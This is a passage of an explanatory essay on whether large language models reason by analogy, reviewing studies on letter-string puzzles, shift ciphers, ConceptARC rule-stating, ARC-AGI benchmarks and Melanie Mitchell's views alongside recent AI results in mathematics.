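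However, converting the letters to numbers also removes what was unfamiliar about the problem, because GPT-4 is then working on 6 7 8 9, and the whole numbers are about the most familiar ordered list there is. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could find a useful translation and carry a relation across within it, but not that it could apply "successor" directly to whatever order it was given, which is what Lewis and Mitchell had designed their alphabets to test. A model without that ability can still be very capable as long as it has the tool and uses it, but GPT-4 failed the nine problems where it did not measure the gap.

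Some errors come from applying a different valid rule. In one sorting problem, `x k l y w` becomes `x y l k w`, and the solver has to change `h r q a j`. Putting the letters in the order of the shuffled alphabet gives `j r q a h`. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives `h a q r j`. A solver who gives this answer has found a real relation and applied it correctly. In the journal version's count, 38% of GPT-4's errors with code followed a valid alternative rule, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found among people.

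The resemblance doesn't hold everywhere. In their easier puzzles, Stevenson and colleagues looked for the most literal kind of answer, such as changing gh to gc because ab had changed to ac. Adults and children almost never gave it, but the four models did in 5% to 21% of their answers. This suggests that the models weigh the possible rules differently from people, though it doesn't prove that they lack a concept, since the literal answers are also defensible.

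### How often a model has met the task

In her October 2024 post *The LLM Reasoning Debate Heats Up*, Mitchell discusses studies of a rival explanation, which is that models do better on tasks and answers that are common in their training text, even when the reasoning required is the same.

One of Mitchell's favourite papers is *Embers of Autoregression*, in which Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reverse the order of the words in a sequence. The correct answer was sometimes an ordinary sentence, such as "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time," and sometimes nonsense. The procedure is the same either way, but GPT-4 was right 97% of the time when the answer was probable text and 53% when it was improbable.

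McCoy and colleagues also used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of two, "jazz" becomes "lcbb". GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 did much better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, probably because people online often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, so the training text contains many examples.

These ciphers bear on the dispute about counting, because shifting a letter by three places means taking its successor three times. In a follow-up study, Akshara Prabhakar, Thomas Griffiths and McCoy gave models a worked example with the steps written out, and GPT-4's accuracy rose from near zero to 32%. Claude 3 did best with very small shifts and with shifts close to 26, which amount to a few steps backwards. A solver that sometimes slips as it moves along the alphabet would show this pattern, which fits Webb's view that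 models have trouble keeping their place in a list. But accuracy also jumped at 13, the shift farthest from either end, which only familiarity explains. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that the models combined memory, probability and error-prone reasoning.

A shuffled alphabet is both rare in training text and awkward to count through, and either could explain a model's failure on it. GPT-4's success with code doesn't show which one does, because turning letters into numbers makes the counting exact and the order familiar.

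Mitchell's third example is *GSM-Symbolic*, a paper by a group at Apple that tested models on school mathematics problems with the names and numbers changed. Every model lost accuracy, though the best, such as GPT-4o, lost very little. Adding an irrelevant detail lowered accuracy more, even for the best models. The Apple group did not test people. Mitchell guessed that such changes would also confuse many people, but that "perhaps unlike LLMs" they could overcome their biases by deliberating carefully.

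This concession is significant because, if people have similar biases, a drop in accuracy on unusual versions is not by itself a sign that a solver cannot reason. What would matter is whether the solver can notice the bias and correct for it, and a test that requires an immediate answer gives a model little chance to do so. Some critics object that better prompts would have improved the models' results. Mitchell reasonably replies that when LLMs did well on the original problems with plain prompts, many people cited this as proof of "emergent" reasoning and did not ask for further tests. But she leaves open the case of models that deliberate, writing that it "remains to be seen" whether the same problems would affect OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model released the month before.

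### Evidence from a new kind of puzzle

In *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024) avoided the alphabet dispute by inventing puzzles that pair words with symbols. For example, if "square" goes with C C C, "rectangle" with c c c and "circle" with C C, what goes with "oval"? The expected answer is c c, because an oval relates to a circle roughly as a rectangle does to a square. They tested 194 people, mostly Brown University undergraduates, and seven models. Only GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 405B did well enough for a detailed comparison. On the basic version, none of the three did significantly worse than people.

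Some of the results support Webb. In one set of puzzles, the number of symbols depended on a property such as how many legs an animal has. GPT-4 matched the expected answer only 20% to 30% of the time, compared with 50% to 60% for people. It also failed a simpler test of producing the right number of characters. But GPT-4 scored about 70%, and people about 40%, when the symbols depended on two properties that weren't numbers on their own, such as a family member's sex and generation. GPT-4 therefore probably struggled with the numbers in the leg puzzles, not the analogy. Claude 3 did about as well as people on all of these puzzles.

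Other differences had nothing to do with counting. When Musker and colleagues changed the order of the lines in a puzzle, people did as well as before, but all three models did significantly worse. Unrelated words also lowered scores. With only the symbols, GPT-4 completed about 90% of the patterns, much like people. When "banana", "fireplace", "bean" and "plug" stood beside the same sort of symbols, it could have done just as well by ignoring the words, but its score dropped about 60 points below its score on the basic version, while people's dropped about 15. Only 14 people took the versions with unrelated words, so the human figure is approximate, but the models' drop is large.

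Musker and colleagues also object that researchers often explain away a model's success as a shortcut but accept its failure as proof that an ability is missing. With human subjects, psychologists allow that either result can mislead, because someone may understand a task and still fail it for some other reason. The same caution applies to GPT-4's failure on unfamiliar alphabets. The failure shows that its ability was unreliable, which undermines the claim that it reasoned about as generally as people do, but doesn't show that it had no such ability. Its errors with reordered lines and unrelated words also show unreliability, and the dispute over counting doesn't affect them.

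### Does the gap remain?

GPT-4 using code had already caught up with people in 2024, at least on the simplest kind of problem in a shuffled alphabet. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still lagged behind people when they used neither code nor written reasoning. These 2024 models are the newest in the study by Stevenson and colleagues, which was published in a journal in April 2026. Neither that study nor Lewis and Mitchell's included reasoning models, so they don't show whether the gap persists in current systems.

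Recent reviews rely on the same older results. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) attributes the GPT models' failures on new alphabets to difficulties with retrieval, abstraction and re-representation, but Webb and colleagues credit GPT-4 with re-representation when it can run code. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also bases its discussion of letter strings on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

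*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tests newer models, but only small ones and only on the ordinary alphabet. With two solved examples in the prompt, a Qwen model and a Gemma model solved most problems in which the last letter moves forward one place. They had more trouble moving the first letter back one place. The Gemma model got that letter right only 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. Small models can evidently have trouble with "predecessor" even in a familiar order.

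The closest evidence on a reasoning model comes from matrix problems. Camposampiero and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped steeply on noisier versions, despite its written reasoning. They also tested a program that combines a neural network with explicit rules. Its accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 88.0%, so the noisier problems were still solvable.

Letter strings are probably easier for reasoning models, because these models can write out their steps and go through a list of 26 letters one at a time. A current reasoning model would probably find `p d i s`. That would show that it can solve the puzzle, but not that it recognises succession in a new list as readily as the children in Stevenson's study did.

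## Whether a right answer shows the intended abstraction

Mitchell has more recently asked models to state their rule along with their answer, to find out which idea a right answer is based on. The puzzles are coloured grids in the style of ARC, the corpus François Chollet published in 2019.

An ARC puzzle has a few demonstrations, each showing a grid before and after some change. The solver works out the change and applies it to a new grid, and must get every cell right. In one puzzle of this kind, the first grid in each demonstration contains several coloured shapes, and the second is missing only the highest and lowest. The solver should remove the highest and lowest shapes from the new grid, whatever their size or colour.

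In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, Mitchell lists three things she liked about ARC. A solver should need no special training, only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and boundaries. It should need only one to four demonstrations, and it should ideally use little computation on each new puzzle.

By early 2024 the best programs solved about 35% of ARC's private test puzzles. A prize competition that year raised this to about 55%. The winning teams trained an LLM on large numbers of extra puzzles, trained it again on altered copies of each test puzzle's demonstrations, or generated many candidate answers and chose among them. Mitchell was surprised that these methods worked so well and "a bit disappointed", because they went against everything she had liked about the test.

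### What o3's score showed

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% on a separate set of 100 unpublished puzzles. It made six attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of about $20 per puzzle, and gave its most common answer. With 1,024 attempts it scored 87.5%, at an estimated total cost of more than $1 million. OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles.

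Earlier that year, Chollet had said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he doubted an LLM would reach 80% on ARC within a year. If one did so by training on millions of similar puzzles, he said, that would still be memorisation. But he called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough" and said the model could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. He also thought that ARC was nearing the end of its usefulness and that AI was still far from general human ability.

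Mitchell called the result amazing but objected to the amount of computation. She first described the approach as "brute-force", then conceded that this wasn't quite right, since the model generates its attempts intelligently. More importantly, she asked whether o3 had used the abstractions that ARC was meant to test. She compared o3 with a neural network that played the video game Breakout very well but did dramatically worse when researchers moved the paddle up a few pixels. The network had apparently learned what to do for particular arrangements of pixels, without any concept of a paddle or a ball.

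Mitchell asked for systems to be tested on variations of the same puzzle, and on the same concept in other puzzles and outside ARC. She also wanted researchers to study how the systems work internally and whether they could explain their answers using the intended concepts.

### Asking for the rule

Mitchell already had a suitable set of puzzles in ConceptARC, which she published with Arseny Moskvichev and Victor Vikram Odouard in 2023. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for 480 tests in all. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people. Each group uses its concept in different ways, so a trick that works on one puzzle will often fail on another, but a solver that has the concept should be able to handle the whole group.

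In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues gave all 480 tests to three reasoning models. Mitchell, a co-author, presented the study in her newsletter that October. The team's latest figures, from October 2026, still cover the same models.

The models received each grid either as a table of digits, with one digit for each colour, or as an image. In some runs they could also write and run Python code. The human figure comes from the 2023 ConceptARC study, in which people saw images and drew their answers. These are the accuracies with a medium amount of reasoning:

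| Solver | Text | Text and Python | Image | Image and Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| People | not tested | not tested | 73% | not tested |

With text, o3 did slightly better than people. Without Python, Claude would have scored 72.5% if the team had accepted correct grids in the wrong format. More reasoning helped o3 with text but not with images. With images, Python helped much more, probably because it let o3 use image-processing software to read the grid.

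Each model also had to state its rule in words. Team members compared the rules with those of the puzzles' designers and sorted them into three main groups:

- Correct and intended: the rule fits the demonstrations and uses the concept the designers had in mind.
- Correct but unintended: the rule fits the demonstrations in some other way.
- Incorrect: the rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

In one puzzle, the solver has to pick out the colour in the middle of the input, and one person gave this as the rule. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often, sort them from low to high and take the second. This fitted the demonstrations and gave the right answer, but the digits are arbitrary labels for colours, so numbering the colours differently could break Claude's rule without changing the puzzle.

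The next table covers only right answers. The models had text input and Python.

| Solver | Intended | Unintended | Incorrect | Could not be classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. Beger and colleagues conclude that when the input is text, accuracy overstates how well models capture the intended abstractions.

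When the tasks are given as images, accuracy understates how often the models find the intended abstraction. In the runs with Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tests but got only 29.2% right. Gemini stated it for 23.5% and got 5.8% right, and Claude stated it for 14.4% and got 6.9% right. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or the position of an object, so they could have the right idea and still draw the wrong answer. When o3 went from text to images, its accuracy fell by 46 percentage points, but the share of tests for which it stated the intended rule fell by only about 17 points, from roughly 57% to 40%.

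The gap in shortcut use between o3 (27%) and people (7%) is uncertain because almost a fifth of the rules behind people's right answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those rules were shortcuts, the human figure would be 26%, about the same as o3's. That is unlikely, and the figure was 9% among the rules the team could classify. The original study also collected no rules for wrong answers.

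People also saw pictures, while the models in this comparison read digits. Human rules more often included words such as "object" or "square", and the models' rules more often included "cell" or "column", which may partly reflect this difference in format. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given digits might take some of the same shortcuts, but reply that others had treated high scores on this text format as proof of humanlike abstraction. That is a good answer to those claims, but it leaves open how much of the difference between people and models comes from the format.

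### Can the rules be trusted?

A model could find an answer one way and describe another. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid a model produced followed from the rule it stated. When the tasks were given as text, the grid followed from the rule in 92% to 98% of the cases they could assess. A model might still have made up the rule afterwards to fit its answer.

Mitchell told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that the steps a reasoning model writes out are not necessarily faithful to what happens inside it, and that many of them can be removed. The rules in her study are part of the models' final answers rather than these steps, but they could be unfaithful for the same reason.

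The wrong answers are more convincing evidence. About half of o3's wrong answers with text and Python came with an unintended rule that fitted every demonstration. Such a rule would be hard to make up afterwards, because it would have to fit all the demonstrations and also produce one particular wrong grid. So the rules probably reflect, at least roughly, how o3 reached many of its answers.

Beger and colleagues do not call unintended rules incorrect, since many rules can fit a few examples, as with letter strings. But the solver also has to predict the next grid. When o3 stated the intended rule, its answer was right about 96% of the time, compared with about 55% when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. The designers decide which answer counts as right, but people can usually see what they had in mind. For 476 of the 480 tests, at least one person gave the intended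 rule.

A shortcut doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept, though. When the team ran 48 of the tests three times, each model's rules fell into the same group on all three runs only 54% to 56% of the time, so a model might use a shortcut once and the intended idea the next time. Beger and colleagues also note that other prompts might produce better results. The study does show that these models did not reliably choose the intended idea over others that fit.

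### Could the models have seen the puzzles?

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so any of the models might have trained on it. That could raise their accuracy without improving their grasp of the concepts. Researchers could avoid this with secret puzzles, but testing a company's model usually means sending the puzzles to the company.

Beger and colleagues looked for signs of such training in a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the public evaluation puzzles of the original ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. They replaced the ten digits with symbols such as ! and ?, which leaves the puzzles themselves unchanged. Each range shows the results of two runs:

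| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% to 80.8% | 63.2% to 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% to 23.5% | 13.5% to 16.8% |

The researchers think training on ARC puzzles had adapted GPT-5.2 too closely to the usual digits. It might also have been using the order of the digits as a shortcut, or have found tables of symbols harder to read. The test was preliminary and had no human participants. GPT-5.2 still solved about two-thirds of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols, so most of its success on that benchmark did not depend on the digits.

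### Newer models, newer puzzles

AI systems have since solved most of ARC-AGI-2 too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system solved 91.25% of the private puzzles in the competition whose results came out in December, up from a winning score of 24.03% the year before. Three other teams passed 85%. Mitchell's objection to the cost of o3 applies less to these winners, which can run offline. A model with only 76 million parameters, tiny for an LLM, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. But Faisal attributes the year's progress partly to systems that adapt during the test, an approach that had disappointed Mitchell in 2024.

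The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, appeared in March 2026. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes it as a test of adapting to unfamiliar interactive environments. The solver plays small games without being told the rules or the goal. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave that model's score as 62.7%. By December, according to Faisal, the leading models had these scores:

| Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's own software |
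|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The provider's software lets GPT-6.2 Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved long-standing problems in mathematics but did badly on these games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense a long history. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with the new settings.

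These results support Mitchell's view that a score is different from an ability, though here the score understated the ability. They also suggest that some apparent gaps in a model's intelligence come from how it was tested. Shortcuts may be harder to sustain in a game with several levels, since a rule that works by coincidence has more chances to fail. But the scores alone aren't enough to tell which concepts the models used, and Beger and colleagues have not repeated their analysis of rules on models this recent.

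### Mitchell's position and AI mathematics

Mitchell was still sceptical in March 2026. She told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that dealing with novelty takes something like a "world model", an internal model of how things work, and that analogy is very much part of this. She didn't think LLMs had that capacity yet. She also said that people are less general than they seem, and that much of their generality comes from living among others.

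The title of Mitchell's June piece in The Yale Review, *Jagged Intelligence*, refers to AI's uneven abilities, such as excelling at advanced mathematics but sometimes failing at elementary problems. A person's skills are usually a better guide to what else they can do. She argued that benchmarks hide this unevenness when models have trained on the questions, or when researchers measure only accuracy. For example, one neural network that classified skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because doctors' pictures of malignant lesions often included one.

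Since then AI has helped prove some of the most famous open conjectures. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that had been open since 1859. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct.

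Claude could not have remembered the proof, because nobody had written it before. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, suggested to Quanta in July that reasoning models work by "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. A model might build a new proof this way from familiar steps, with software to reject the bad attempts. But human mathematicians build on familiar steps too, and choosing and combining them to settle a question open since 1859 is a way of dealing with novelty. Mitchell's statement in March is therefore hard to defend for mathematics, even allowing for Alpöge's part in the work.

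Success in mathematics does less to weaken Mitchell's argument about shortcuts. A checked proof is correct no matter how the model found it, but a diagnosis based on a ruler in the photo may be wrong for the next patient. Success in mathematics also doesn't guarantee that a model will pick the intended rule in a grid puzzle.

Mitchell's closest answer to the challenge from mathematics came in July, before the Riemann proof. Quanta asked how much it matters whether anyone understands the process inside a reasoning model, and she said it depends. She gave the example of AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which seems to work although nobody knows what statistical associations it relies on. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta it was more productive to discuss what models can do than to explain their successes away. He also said a weakness Apple's researchers had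 found in earlier reasoning models was absent from GPT-5.5 and later models.

In August Mitchell discussed AI's recent mathematical breakthroughs again on a Quanta Magazine podcast, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She called AI an "alien intelligence" and proposed studying it with methods that psychologists use on babies and animals. Her cautionary example was a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' unconscious movements. That comparison doesn't work for the Riemann hypothesis, since nobody knew the proof and could not have revealed it.
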